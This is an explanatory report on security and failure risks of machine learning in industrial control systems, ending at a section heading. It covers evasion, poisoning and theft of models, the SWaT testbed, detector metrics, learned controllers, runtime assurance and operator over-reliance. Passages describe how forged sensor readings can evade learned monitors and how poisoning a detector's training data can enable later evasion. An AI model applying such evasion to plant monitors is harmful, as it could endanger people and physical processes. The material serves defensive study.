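# Security and failure risks of machine learning in industrial control systems, layer by layer

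## What is an industrial control system, and where does machine learning run in it?

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of sensors, controllers, actuators, networks and operator stations that runs a physical process, such as water supply, power generation, chemical production or product assembly. It is one kind of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or changes physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. Much of what an ICS does follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. A machine learning program instead derives its rule from recorded examples, so how well the rule works depends on which examples were used and how much the plant has changed since they were recorded.

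### One control cycle

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a small working treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design that researchers use for security experiments. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (Umer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes its first stage as a tank with a level sensor at the top, a motorised valve and a flow meter on the inlet pipe, and a pump that sends water to the next stage. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that continuously repeats the same short program, controls the valve and pump. It reads the water level, compares it with limits that engineers chose, then opens or shuts the valve and starts or stops the pump. The water level changes in response, and the PLC reads it again.

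The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the general form of this loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor sends a measurement to a controller, which computes a command from the measurement and a target value, called the set point. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command. Loops can be nested, with the output of one becoming the set point of another, and cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. The basic loop doesn't check whether a reading is true, so if the reading indicates a full tank, the PLC treats the tank as full even if it isn't.

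Operators monitor the control loops on a human-machine interface, a screen that shows readings and lets them change set points. For equipment spread over a wide area, such as pipelines or a power grid, the interface is part of a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, software that gathers plant data and lets operators issue commands. A SCADA control centre might poll its field sites every five seconds, or once a minute. A refinery or power station on a single site more often has a distributed control system, which coordinates many local controllers. Both kinds of system store their readings in a historian, a database of past measurements, where most of a plant's models get their training data.

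### Levels, zones and the separate safety system

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to group this equipment into levels by its distance from the process. Level 0 holds the field devices (sensors and actuators), and level 1 holds controllers such as PLCs. Level 2 holds the systems that supervise a single process or line, which are the SCADA or distributed control system and its operator screens. Level 3 holds the systems that cover the whole site, including the historian. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks.

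Engineers also divide a plant into zones, which are groups of systems with the same security needs, and link the zones only through controlled connections called conduits. Zones need not match levels; for example, two pumping stations can both be at level 1 but in different zones. NIST advises firewall rules that permit connections only between adjacent levels or zones, so that a business computer at level 4 cannot connect directly to a PLC at level 1. A unidirectional gateway is a stricter conduit that passes data only one way. Placed between levels 2 and 3, it lets measurements flow up to the historian and protects the controllers from an intruder at a higher level, but it also prevents any model at level 3 from sending set points back down.

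The safety instrumented system (SIS) brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a predetermined limit. It has its own sensors, logic and final elements, such as shut-off valves. Engineers grade how reliably each safety function must work by its safety integrity level. Because the SIS has to work when the ordinary control system has failed, designers historically kept the two physically separate, with no connection at all. NIST describes newer products that combine control and safety functions and let the two exchange data, though the safety part must still meet the same international standard.

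### Why a plant is not an office network

An office network can tolerate a delay of a second or two, but a control loop often cannot, and NIST lists both high delay and irregular delay as unacceptable in OT. A model inside a loop therefore has to produce its output within every control cycle, on whatever processor the controller has.

Many industrial processes run continuously, and restarting a computer can stop production. Operators therefore plan outages days or weeks ahead, and both the vendor and the plant test a software update before anyone installs it. Retraining a model changes the plant's software, so it requires the same planning and testing. Weekly or nightly retraining, which suits an online shop, is therefore a poor fit for a plant.

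NIST puts the lifetime of OT components at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for office components. Many older devices lack encryption, error logging or password protection, and don't have the spare memory to add them. A learned detector therefore often has to run on separate hardware and monitor the equipment passively.

The risk of physical harm is the most important difference between plant and office systems, and it shapes the others. Office security mainly protects data, while plant security puts human safety first and the process second. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable. For example, automatically blocking suspicious traffic is routine in an office, but in a plant it might stop a legitimate command to close a valve.

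Machines in an industrial control system exchange messages on a schedule, so their traffic is more regular than traffic generated by people. This makes it easier for defenders to spot departures from the pattern.

### Where models run, and in what role

The effect of a wrong output depends mostly on who or what receives it. Some models move an actuator or change a set point with no person in between. Others give a forecast or recommendation to a person, who decides what to do. A third group raises alarms. In this group, process monitors check sensor and actuator values for attacks or faults, and network detectors check communication traffic for attacks.

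The table below takes its levels and uses from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published on 3 December 2025. This report adds the last column, which sorts the uses by role.

| Purdue level | Uses of machine learning | Wording in the guidance | Role |
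|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Source of training data; spotting significant deviations | Possible ("may", "can") | Mostly none; watching |
| 1: local controllers | Local anomaly detection, load balancing, keeping a known safe state, all with small pre-trained models | Present fact, for "some modern PLCs" and similar controllers | Watching, acting |
| 2: local supervision | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators | Possible ("may") | Watching |
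| 3: site supervision | Predicting maintenance needs from historian data; recommendations to operators | Possible ("may") | Advising |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Improving business processes, including with language models and AI agents; threat detection on combined plant and office data | Possible ("may", "can") | Advising, watching |

CISA and its partner agencies describe these applications as "established and potential" without marking which are which. Their wording presents only the small models inside controllers as existing practice, but fault alerts and maintenance forecasts are probably well established too. The agencies write elsewhere that plants typically use predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, and that machine learning and statistical techniques have served critical-infrastructure engineering for many years. How far AI agents have moved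 into actual use is much less clear. The table shows the range of uses but not how common each one is, and no reliable survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to provide those figures.

Role and level do not correspond exactly. In *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when sorting 101 studies into layers. Their physical and control layers correspond mainly to Purdue levels 0 to 2, and their application layer to levels 3 to 5. They settled unclear cases by asking where the data came from and where the decision took effect. They put methods that directly affect control logic or commands in the control layer, and methods that only analyse logs or aggregated data in the application layer.

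A model's role can change without retraining. A network detector that only raises alarms starts to intervene in the system if it is connected to a device that blocks traffic automatically, which is why NIST suggests keeping such blocking at the higher levels of the plant. Similarly, a model's recommendations can become close to commands if nobody is able to check them. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely heavily on a model may lose the manual skills they would need when it fails.

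### Five ways for a model to fail

Engineers train a model *f* on data *D*. In use, the model receives an input *x*, such as the last minute of readings from the tank, and produces an output *f*(*x*), which may be a decision on whether to raise an alarm, a forecast or a set point. Five kinds of failure differ in what goes wrong with *f*, *D*, *x* or the process itself.

| Failure mode | In terms of *f*, *D* and *x* | Example at the tank | Origin |
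|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Someone changes *x* during use so that *f*(*x*) is wrong; *f* and *D* stay as they were | A forged level reading looks normal to the monitor while the tank overflows | Attack |
| Poisoning | Someone corrupts *D*, so that training or retraining produces a different *f* | Forged readings enter the historian, and the retrained monitor accepts them as normal | Attack |
| Model theft | Someone copies *f*, or recovers its parameters or part of *D* | An outsider collects the monitor's answers until a copy gives the same ones | Attack |
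| Selection bias | *D* does not represent the inputs *x* that *f* meets in use | The training data cover only the dry season | Accident |
| Concept drift | The process changes after training, so that *f* no longer fits it | A replacement pump moves more water per minute than the old one | Accident |

Kim and colleagues separate the three attacks by when and how they happen. Poisoning happens before or during training, evasion happens after the model is in service, and extraction, their word for theft, works through repeated queries to a finished model. Theft endangers the process indirectly, because an attacker can practice evasion on the copy in private, but it does not by itself make any output wrong.

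Evading a monitor needs no access to its training, but an attacker may still have a reason to poison it. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, who studied poisoning of learned attack detectors, say it is difficult to do much physical damage while also evading a neural-network detector. An attacker who wants to do such damage may therefore corrupt the detector's training first, either to make the detector useless or to make later evasion possible.

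With selection bias, *D* was already unrepresentative when training began, whereas with drift it may have been representative then and the plant changed afterwards. The usual terminology blurs this distinction. CISA and its partners define "model drift" as a loss of accuracy over time caused by data that the initial training data did not represent, which would include a model trained in the dry season losing accuracy in its first winter. Under the table's definitions that is selection bias, because the plant has not changed, and the remedy is better coverage in *D* rather than monitoring for change.

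"Accident" describes only how a weakness arose, and an attacker can still exploit it. For example, an attacker who learns that a monitor's training data included no winter can wait until winter to attack. The five cases can also look alike in the control room, because an odd or missing alarm doesn't show whether somebody forged the input or the pump is new.

### The SWaT recording

Testing a process monitor requires data that includes attacks, which operators of real plants seldom have or share. Earlier public recordings from small power, gas and water testbeds at Mississippi State University contained unintended patterns that let a learning algorithm easily pick out the attacks. Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) therefore recorded their own data, which they describe in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*.

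SWaT produces five gallons (about 19 litres) of filtered water a minute in six stages: intake, chemical dosing, ultrafiltration, dechlorination under ultraviolet lamps, reverse osmosis and storage. Each stage has its own PLC. The recording has 51 columns, one for each of 25 sensors and 26 actuators. Goh and colleagues list one of those sensors, a level transmitter, as an actuator. Some of the actuators do nothing, because several are backup pumps and one pump was not yet in place.

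The recording began on 22 December 2015 and ran continuously for 11 days at one reading a second, producing 946,722 samples. The team describes seven days of normal running followed by four days with attacks, but the sample counts suggest a different split. *SRLR* (2025), which proposes a way to recover a PLC's logic from data to detect attacks, gives 495,000 samples for training and 449,919 for testing, or 5.7 days and 5.2 days at one sample a second.

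Even the normal data needed some selection. The tanks started empty and took five to six hours to fill, so the data begin with a start-up period very different from steady operation. iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, the data page of the research centre that runs the testbed, offers two versions of the normal data. In the original, the first half hour shows the water level in the raw-water tank changing with no flow in or out, because staff were draining the tank for maintenance. Those readings break a physical invariant, a relation that the process must obey: inflow minus outflow equals the change in stored volume. The second version omits that half hour, so only a model trained on the original learns that such readings can occur.

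Goh and colleagues assumed an intruder who already had access to the network link between the SCADA system and the PLCs and could alter messages there. They launched 36 attacks, of which 26 targeted a single point in one stage, four targeted several points in one stage, and six spanned multiple stages. In one attack, they held the level reading of the first tank at a false value for 12 minutes to try to make the tank overflow, and the readings took nearly two hours to settle. In another, a false high reading caused the PLC to keep a pump running while the real level fell below the low mark.

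The number 36 reflects the work needed to produce the attacks, not an estimate of what attackers might do. Umer and colleagues say that people designed and launched the attacks by hand, that this required a thorough understanding of how the stages interact, and that some attempts had no effect. Sources also count the attacks differently. iTrust and *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) give 41 attacks, while *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) groups the labelled seconds into 35 separate segments. Papers that claim to have tested on "all" the attacks may therefore mean different numbers.

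iTrust has published further recordings, most recently a 100-hour run of December 2023. That run contains no attacks, and a recording from July 2019 holds one hour with six of them. This may explain why researchers in 2026 still return to the 2015 data, which *DKD-KAN* (2026) describes as the most commonly studied version.

### How to score a detector

A detector can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. It can raise an alarm during an attack (a true positive, TP) or stay quiet in normal running (a true negative, TN). It can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong (a false positive, FP) or miss an attack (a false negative, FN). The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

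- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are correct
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of attacks that the detector catches
- false-negative rate = FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − recall, the share that it misses
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high

Accuracy, the share of all samples that a detector labels correctly, is misleading when attacks are rare. *DKD-KAN* reports 395,298 normal samples and 54,621 attack samples in the attack part of the SWaT recording. On this data, a detector that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 87.86% and a recall of zero. A detector that raised an alarm on every sample would have perfect recall, but a precision of 0.12 and an F1 of about 0.22.

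*SRLR* compares detectors on a system that keeps the frequency of a power grid steady, with a malicious controller as the attacker. One detector, a neural network known as DAGMM, caught every attack sample but had an average precision of 0.16, so about five alarms in six were false. CISA and its partners list alarm errors as a separate risk because they distract operators and can lead to needless shutdowns.

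Precision also depends on how often attacks occur, which is a property of the test and not of the detector. If a share π of samples belongs to attacks, and a detector has recall *r* and raises false alarms on a share *a* of normal samples, then

precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *a*(1 − π)).

A detector with *r* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.01 has a precision of 0.93 on SWaT, where π is 0.12. In a plant where attacks took up one second in ten thousand, the same detector would have a precision below 0.01, so more than 99 in 100 alarms would be false. In most plants, attacks surely take up a far smaller share of the time than that.

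Recall can also mislead, because researchers usually count seconds rather than attacks. According to *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, one of the 35 SWaT attack segments, a disruption of the filtration stage, lasted ten hours, although Goh and colleagues write that their attacks lasted from a few minutes to an hour. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, about two thirds of the attack samples in the recording. A detector that caught only that segment would have a recall of roughly 0.66 if counted by second, but 0.03 if counted by attack.

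## What can go wrong when a model takes part in a control loop?

A learned model in a PLC's control cycle can supply an estimate in place of a measurement, classify the plant's state for ordinary controller logic to act on, or compute the command itself. A wrong output reaches the equipment differently in each case, and the loop's feedback corrects fewer of these errors than one might expect.

### A learned estimate in place of a measurement

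Some of the most important quantities in a plant, such as product purity, are slow or expensive to measure. A soft sensor is a model that estimates such a quantity from easily obtained readings such as temperature, pressure and flow. *Comprehensive Analysis on Machine Learning Approaches for Interpretable and Stable Soft Sensors* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to work on process control in 1972. Engineers can build a soft sensor from physical laws, recorded data, or both. If the estimate feeds a controller and is wrong, the controller acts on the wrong value in the next cycle.

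Suppose the true value is *y*, the target is *r*, and the soft sensor reads too high by a constant *b*, so that the controller receives *y* + *b*. Many industrial loops use a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which adds together three terms: one for the present error, one for the accumulated past error and one for the error's rate of change. The controller computes the error as

*e* = *r* − (*y* + *b*).

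The accumulated term keeps changing the command until *e* is zero, so the loop settles where the estimate, *y* + *b*, equals the target, *r*. The true value is then *y* = *r* − *b*. If the purity target is 99.5% and the estimate is 0.3 points too high, the product settles at 99.2% while the screen shows 99.5%.

Feedback does correct a disturbance such as colder feed, because the disturbance changes *y* and the change appears in the estimate. It cannot correct *b*, because the controller has no other value to compare with the target. Better tuning doesn't help either. With only the proportional term, a controller gain *K* and a process that responds with gain *G*, the loop settles at

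*y* = *GK*(*r* − *b*) / (1 + *GK*).

The stronger the controller, the more of the bias it passes on and the closer it brings *y* to *r* − *b*. Engineers can discover *b* only from a measurement independent of the soft sensor, such as a laboratory analysis, and the plant may make substandard product until the next result arrives.

A control loop can also fail when the model relies on a correlation that isn't causal. Cao and colleagues warn that an easily measured variable may have no causal effect on the quantity of interest. If the controller can move a variable that merely accompanied high purity in past data, it can bring the purity estimate to the target without improving the product.

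The bias may come from faults in the physical sensors. *A zero-shot soft sensor modeling approach using adversarial learning* points out that such faults can degrade a learned soft sensor that depends on those sensors. An attacker can also create the bias by evasion, with some choice over its size and direction. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural-Network-Based Soft Sensors* (2022) examined existing evasion methods on industrial soft sensors and proposed two more, which it reported were harder to notice and more likely to lead technicians into wrong operations.

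The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds altered inputs to the training data together with the correct answers. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Enhancement for Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors*, applied it to a model of silicon crystal growth and reported that it balanced resistance to attacks with accuracy on normal inputs "to some extent". A newer defence, from Guo, Li and colleagues (June 2026) in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors*, uses a separate detector to reject inputs with larger alterations and a retrained model to handle the small alterations that detectors tend to miss.

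The test used four attack methods on a soft sensor that estimates how far heat deforms a rotor. The detector classified inputs with 98.4% to 99.6% accuracy. Under small alterations, the original model's mean absolute error rose from 0.0329 to 0.0446 in the most damaging attack and from 0.0391 to 0.0421 in the mildest. The retrained model's error was between 0.0136 and 0.0282 under attack and between 0.0328 and 0.0386 on normal inputs, where it was close to the original model's. It is odd that the retrained model was more accurate on altered inputs than on normal ones, and this may mean that the training fitted these particular attacks. Mean absolute error also treats errors that alternate in sign the same as a constant offset, but in a control loop only the offset moves the process steadily away from its target.

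### A classifier that triggers controller logic

The small models that CISA and its partners describe inside some modern PLCs are classifiers. Each model produces a score, which the PLC program compares with a threshold. The resulting yes or no enters the control logic as a switch signal would, and the logic starts a backup pump or closes a valve.

A small bias in a soft sensor shifts the process a little, but an input that pushes a classifier's score just past the threshold triggers the whole action. The logic may also latch, holding the new state after the score returns to normal. A missed detection leaves the pump off when the process needs it.

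*One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* (Zhuo, Shardt and Ge, 2022) shows that altering a single process variable can make a fault classifier give the wrong answer. Zhuo and colleagues tested their attack on data from the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant, and on data about faults in steel plates. They compared it with the strongest attacks that use full knowledge of the model and alter every variable. The one-variable attack succeeded about as often on the chemical data and more often on the steel data. Adversarial training was an effective defense against it. The classifier did not control anything, but the results suggest that protecting most of a classifier's inputs may not be enough.

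Repetition makes accidental errors a problem too. A classifier that runs ten times a second makes 864,000 decisions a day. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would wrongly trigger the control logic about 8,600 times. Engineers can require three positive results in a row, which would cut this to roughly one false trigger a day if the errors were independent. But errors are rarely independent, because a faulty sensor gives similar readings in successive cycles. The rule also delays the response to a real fault by two cycles.

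### A learned policy that computes the command

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result, and adjusts its policy to earn more reward. The deployed policy π turns a set of observations *o* into a command *u* = π(*o*), such as a valve position, so a false observation can produce a wrong command within one cycle. A PID controller responds to an error by a known formula, whereas a neural network's response to an unusual observation may have any size or direction.

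Many designs keep a conventional controller between the policy and the equipment. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does so for a simulated chemical reactor. A neural network estimates the best command from the temperatures of the reactor and its cooling jacket, since concentration is difficult to measure in real time. A conventional controller then drives the difference between the actual command and the network's answer to zero. This controller cannot correct the network, because it makes the actual command match the network's answer even when that answer is wrong. The paper acknowledges that a mismatch between the training model and the real process makes the learned answer suboptimal, and proposes further training on plant data.

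Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested policies that tune a conventional controller while it runs. In one design, the policy adjusts the three gains of a PID controller at every step, within fixed bounds. In the other, it adjusts a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead with a simplified model of the process. The policy changes how heavily that controller weighs tracking errors against abrupt actuator movements. The team subjected both designs to false data and to denial of service, an attack that interrupts communication, and compared four reward functions:

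- a penalty proportional to the error
- a penalty that grows exponentially with the error
- a reward for reducing the squared error from one step to the next
- a "Lyapunov" reward for reducing *V* = *e*² + λ*I*², where *I* is the accumulated error and λ is a weight

The Lyapunov reward gave the best resilience with a low tracking error. The proportional penalty and the squared-error reward led to faster training but less robust controllers. The predictive controllers were resilient once the process had settled, but took much longer to train than the PID versions.

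One of the study's three resilience measures, adaptive capacity, makes this ranking harder to trust. Garcés and colleagues define it as 1 − *A*/*B*, limited to the range from 0 to 1, where *A* is the mean squared error after recovery and *B* is the mean squared error before the attack. A controller that returns exactly to its earlier accuracy scores 0, the same as one that never recovers. A controller can score high only if it performs better after the attack than before it, which favours one that started badly.

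A mathematical guarantee for a learned controller may also fail to rule out dangerous behavior. *Safety-Critical Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (2020) used the Tennessee Eastman process, which is unstable without feedback, to test a controller that learns during operation. In the denial-of-service test, the attack cancelled the controller's effect on the process. The controller's regret, its extra cost compared with the best fixed controller chosen in hindsight, stayed within the paper's bound. But regret adds up cost over a whole run, so it can stay low despite a brief, dangerous spike.

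*Fixed-Time Resilient Integral Reinforcement Learning for Input-Constrained Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2026) builds the actuator limits into the policy. Its method guarantees that the system reaches a bounded region within a fixed time from any starting point, even under persistent false data and disturbances. If that region extends past a plant's safety limit, the controller can satisfy the guarantee and still cause a shutdown.

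### Late answers, unfamiliar inputs and altered files

CISA and its partners warn that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of OT and that cloud connections can add delay. Average computing time can hide occasional late answers, so Garcés and colleagues record the longest computing time of any step. If one answer in 10,000 is late and the loop runs ten times a second, the controller must handle about 86 late answers a day.

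If an estimate is missing, the controller can reuse the last one, but this is risky in a soft-sensor loop. Suppose the last estimate was slightly below the target. The error then stays positive, the accumulated term grows in every cycle, and the PID controller keeps opening the valve even after the true value has passed the target. Engineers can limit the accumulated term, as Garcés and colleagues do. They can also timestamp every estimate and switch to another control mode once the latest estimate is too old.

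When an input falls outside the training range, a model still produces an answer on time, but the answer may be meaningless. Cao and colleagues list unrealistic predictions and limited ability beyond the training range among the weaknesses of data-driven soft sensors. A control loop can make this worse because a wrong command moves the process, and therefore the model's next input, further from the training data. A simple safeguard is to reject any reading outside the minimum and maximum of the training data, but this misses new combinations of individually normal readings, such as a high flow with a valve almost shut.

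An attacker with access to the controller or a nearby computer can change the model itself instead of its inputs. CISA and its partners warn that attackers can manipulate both models and the software that deploys them to cause wrong results or bypass safety measures. The model's parameters are numbers in a file, as are the constants that convert raw readings to the scale the model expects, so a check that compares only the PLC's program with an approved copy would not detect a change to either. A digital signature on all of these files lets the controller reject altered versions, and a stored good copy lets engineers restore the original. A signature proves only that a file has not changed since somebody approved it, so it gives no protection if the approved model was already faulty.

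### A learned controller in a working plant

The best-documented industrial case is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. JSR, a chemical company, owned the plant when the project began in August 2020, and ENEOS Materials took over the business in April 2022. Yokogawa, a maker of control systems, supplied the reinforcement-learning algorithm.

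Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes because conventional control had not held the liquid level steady while making the most of waste heat. Yokogawa (2022) reports that engineers trained the reinforcement learning policy on a simulator built from the plant's design information, then checked it against past and live data. Operators spent six months reviewing its recommendations and entering the accepted valve settings themselves. The policy then set the valves directly for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Control Global reports that nobody had to take over and that no product failed its specification.

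The plant formally adopted the system in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) states that by then the system had kept working as outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and had used 40% less steam than manual control. ENEOS told Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that the system had run for more than four years without problems related to the model.

Rules limited the policy's outputs, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop the policy and return to ordinary operation. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant employee recalls that operators phoned during the 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The employees also say that the current model keeps the level within 5% of its target and that they would like to reach 2%.

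This is evidence that a learned policy can run a difficult process for years, but all of it comes from the supplier and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. None of these accounts describes a test with forged readings. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says that the same model remained in use after modifications to the plant during a maintenance shutdown, but the company's later customer story says that a new version began operation in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. Unless these were different shutdowns, the plant is weaker evidence of robustness to change than the announcement suggests.

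If operators could adjust the valves every 15 minutes, the process was also slow enough that a few seconds of computing delay would hardly matter and people had time to notice a problem. CISA and its partners advise owners to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. That advice matters more for a fast process.

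### Letting a simpler controller take over

The main safeguard against an unpredictable learned controller is runtime assurance, and its classic form is the Simplex architecture. Engineers verify two simpler parts instead of the learned controller: a backup controller that can keep the process safe, though not necessarily efficient, and a switch that determines when the backup must take over.

Before each command, the switch computes the states the process could be in one cycle later. If the backup could keep the process safe starting from any of them, the switch lets the learned controller's command through. Otherwise the backup takes over. As long as the process starts in a state from which the backup can keep it safe, it stays in the safe range, whatever the learned controller does.

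Suppose a reactor must stay below 90 °C. The learned controller can raise the temperature by at most 1.5 °C in one cycle, and after the backup turns on full cooling, the temperature can rise by another 4 °C before it falls. The switch must hand control to the backup as soon as the temperature exceeds 90 − 1.5 − 4 = 84.5 °C. An attacker who has replaced the learned controller's model file still cannot push the reactor past 90 °C, provided that the files and code of the switch and the backup are intact.

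The guarantee holds only if the figures of 1.5 and 4 °C remain correct, the switch acts on time, the cooling valve responds, and the temperature reading is accurate. If the sensor reads 6 °C too low, the learned controller stays in charge until the reactor reaches 90.5 °C, and the temperature can peak at 96 °C. Engineers can allow for a known measurement error by switching earlier, at 78.5 °C here, but this gives up part of the normal operating range. No such margin is large enough against an attacker who can set the reading to any value. The backup doesn't help either if it uses the same sensor, because it receives the same falsely low reading.

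Limits on commands, like the rules at Yokkaichi, are simpler and need no estimate of the plant's state. If a valve can move by at most 1% of its range per minute, a bad command takes 50 minutes to move it through half its range, which gives people time to react. However, a position within the permitted range can still be wrong for the present conditions. Command limits therefore restrict only how quickly or how far an error acts. A runtime-assurance switch can rule out a specified dangerous state if its measurements are true.

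CISA and its partners recommend thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control, and suggest alternative sensors as one trigger for human intervention. An independent sensor makes an attack harder because the attacker must forge two consistent readings. Another option is to stop using measurements once a detector flags a possible attack. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) includes this fallback in tests on a simulated cart, where one attack adds a constant 0.5 to the position and speed readings from a wheel sensor. After an alarm, the fallback ignores every sensor and relies on a model's prediction of the cart's motion. In the tests, an outside signal marked the end of the attack. A plant would have no such signal, and the prediction would become less reliable the longer the controller went without a measurement.

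## What can go wrong when a model advises operators or sets targets?

A model at the supervisory levels of a plant (Purdue levels 2 and 3) usually sends its output to a person or to lower-level controllers as a set point. Its errors take longer to reach the equipment than errors inside a control loop, but they can affect more equipment.

Models at these levels do more than warn of faults and forecast maintenance. Set-point optimisers search for the targets with the best predicted output or cost, and alarm-ranking models show operators the most urgent alarms first. Language models, which learn to generate text from very large amounts of it, can answer operators' questions or draft PLC code. In *ICS/OT Cybersecurity & AI*, Parsons gives two examples from power generation. One model might recommend a slightly lower turbine load on hot days to save cooling, and another might detect a gradual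 rise in vibration that points to a worn bearing.

Errors in these models can cause harm in four ways. Software may send a wrong target to many controllers without a person checking it first. Operators may accept wrong advice, ignore correct advice after too many false alarms, or lose the skill to run the plant without the model.

### A wrong target for many controllers

An optimiser uses a model to predict the value of each possible set of targets, then picks the set with the highest predicted value among those expected to keep the process within its limits. This favours targets whose value the model overestimates. Suppose 20 sets of targets are equally good, and the model's errors in valuing them are independent, with a standard deviation of 1%. The set with the highest prediction will, on average, look about 1.9% better than it is, even though the model has no bias overall.

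The most profitable setting is often right at a limit. For example, a vessel might have to stay below 10 bar, and the optimiser might choose a target with a predicted pressure of exactly 10 bar. If the model's errors are symmetric around zero, the actual pressure will exceed the limit about half the time. Engineers therefore leave a margin below the limit. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar, a margin of 0.2 bar means the pressure exceeds the limit only about 2% of the time.

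When a model sets the wrong target, the control loop holds the process at that target, so the mistake is hard to see, as with a biased soft sensor. An alarm that compares a measurement with its set point won't go off, but an alarm with a fixed limit still can.

Errors from a single optimiser also add up. If 40 operators each set one steam target with an independent error of about 1 tonne an hour, the errors partly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 6 tonnes an hour (the square root of 40). If one optimiser sets all 40 targets 1 tonne an hour too high, the total is off by 40 tonnes an hour. Every target can be within its own limits while the total exceeds what the boilers can supply, so the plant also needs a check on the total.

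### How often people accept wrong advice

A person between the model and the controllers helps only if that person notices bad advice. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested this with 88 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The task resembles control-room work. Five subsystems keep quantities such as oxygen and pressure within range, and faults such as blocked valves or defective sensors disturb them. An automated aid diagnosed each fault and carried out the repair once the participant confirmed the diagnosis. Participants could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and history graphs.

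The students had about four hours of training and had to pass a test before taking part. The researchers told them that the aid was imperfect and that they should always cross-check it. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 44 participants who had never seen the aid fail, nine (about 20%) followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two (4.5%) of the 44 who had seen it give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The difference was statistically significant, but with only 11 errors in total, the percentages are rough.

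Six of those 11 participants had not looked at every reading they needed. The other five had, and still accepted the diagnosis. Four of these five seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. A log showing that an operator opened the right screens is therefore weak evidence that the operator checked the diagnosis.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports error rates from 21% to 75% in earlier experiments with similar tasks. The highest figure comes from *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), which had only 24 participants. Those who experienced missed alarms during training became better at catching later misses, but were no less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Training probably has to include the particular kind of failure that operators need to catch.

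Experienced operators might do better than students, but probably not well enough to be relied on. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds the same bias in novices and experts and concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Reichenbach's results suggest that seeing the aid fail can at least reduce it.

Some of the clearest figures on how wrong advice affects professionals come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The effect may be smaller in a plant, where an operator can often check a suggestion against another instrument.

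### Measured benefits of advice

The same line of research shows why plants want these aids. Manzey and colleagues compared 56 students who worked either manually or with one of three aids. The first aid gave only a diagnosis, the second added a list of actions, and the third carried out the actions after confirmation. Students with an aid did better on the main and side tasks and reported a lower workload.

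In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) put 47 participants in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. All participants had procedures on screen, and one of the two groups also had a box with AI suggestions. Abbas and colleagues report that the AI lowered perceived workload and improved awareness of the situation in the scenarios they considered. They also describe an earlier nuclear study with 32 graduate students, in which a decision aid reduced both errors and decision time by 25%. But they treated the AI's suggestions as optimal in the formaldehyde experiment, so it couldn't measure the effects of wrong ones.

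In the medical experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer advice reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect advice increased them by 86.6%. On those figures, an aid reduces total errors if its advice is right more than about 60% of the time. This threshold is low, but the calculation assumes all errors are equally serious. An attacker who can make the aid fail would choose the moment when a wrong answer does the most damage.

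Savings measured in working plants are harder to attribute to a model's advice. At Yokkaichi, operators first reviewed the learned policy's recommendations, but the reported steam saving came after the policy had taken direct control. CISA and its partners describe a generator maintenance model with a goal of reducing downtime by 25%, but the example is fictional.

### Ignored warnings and lost skills

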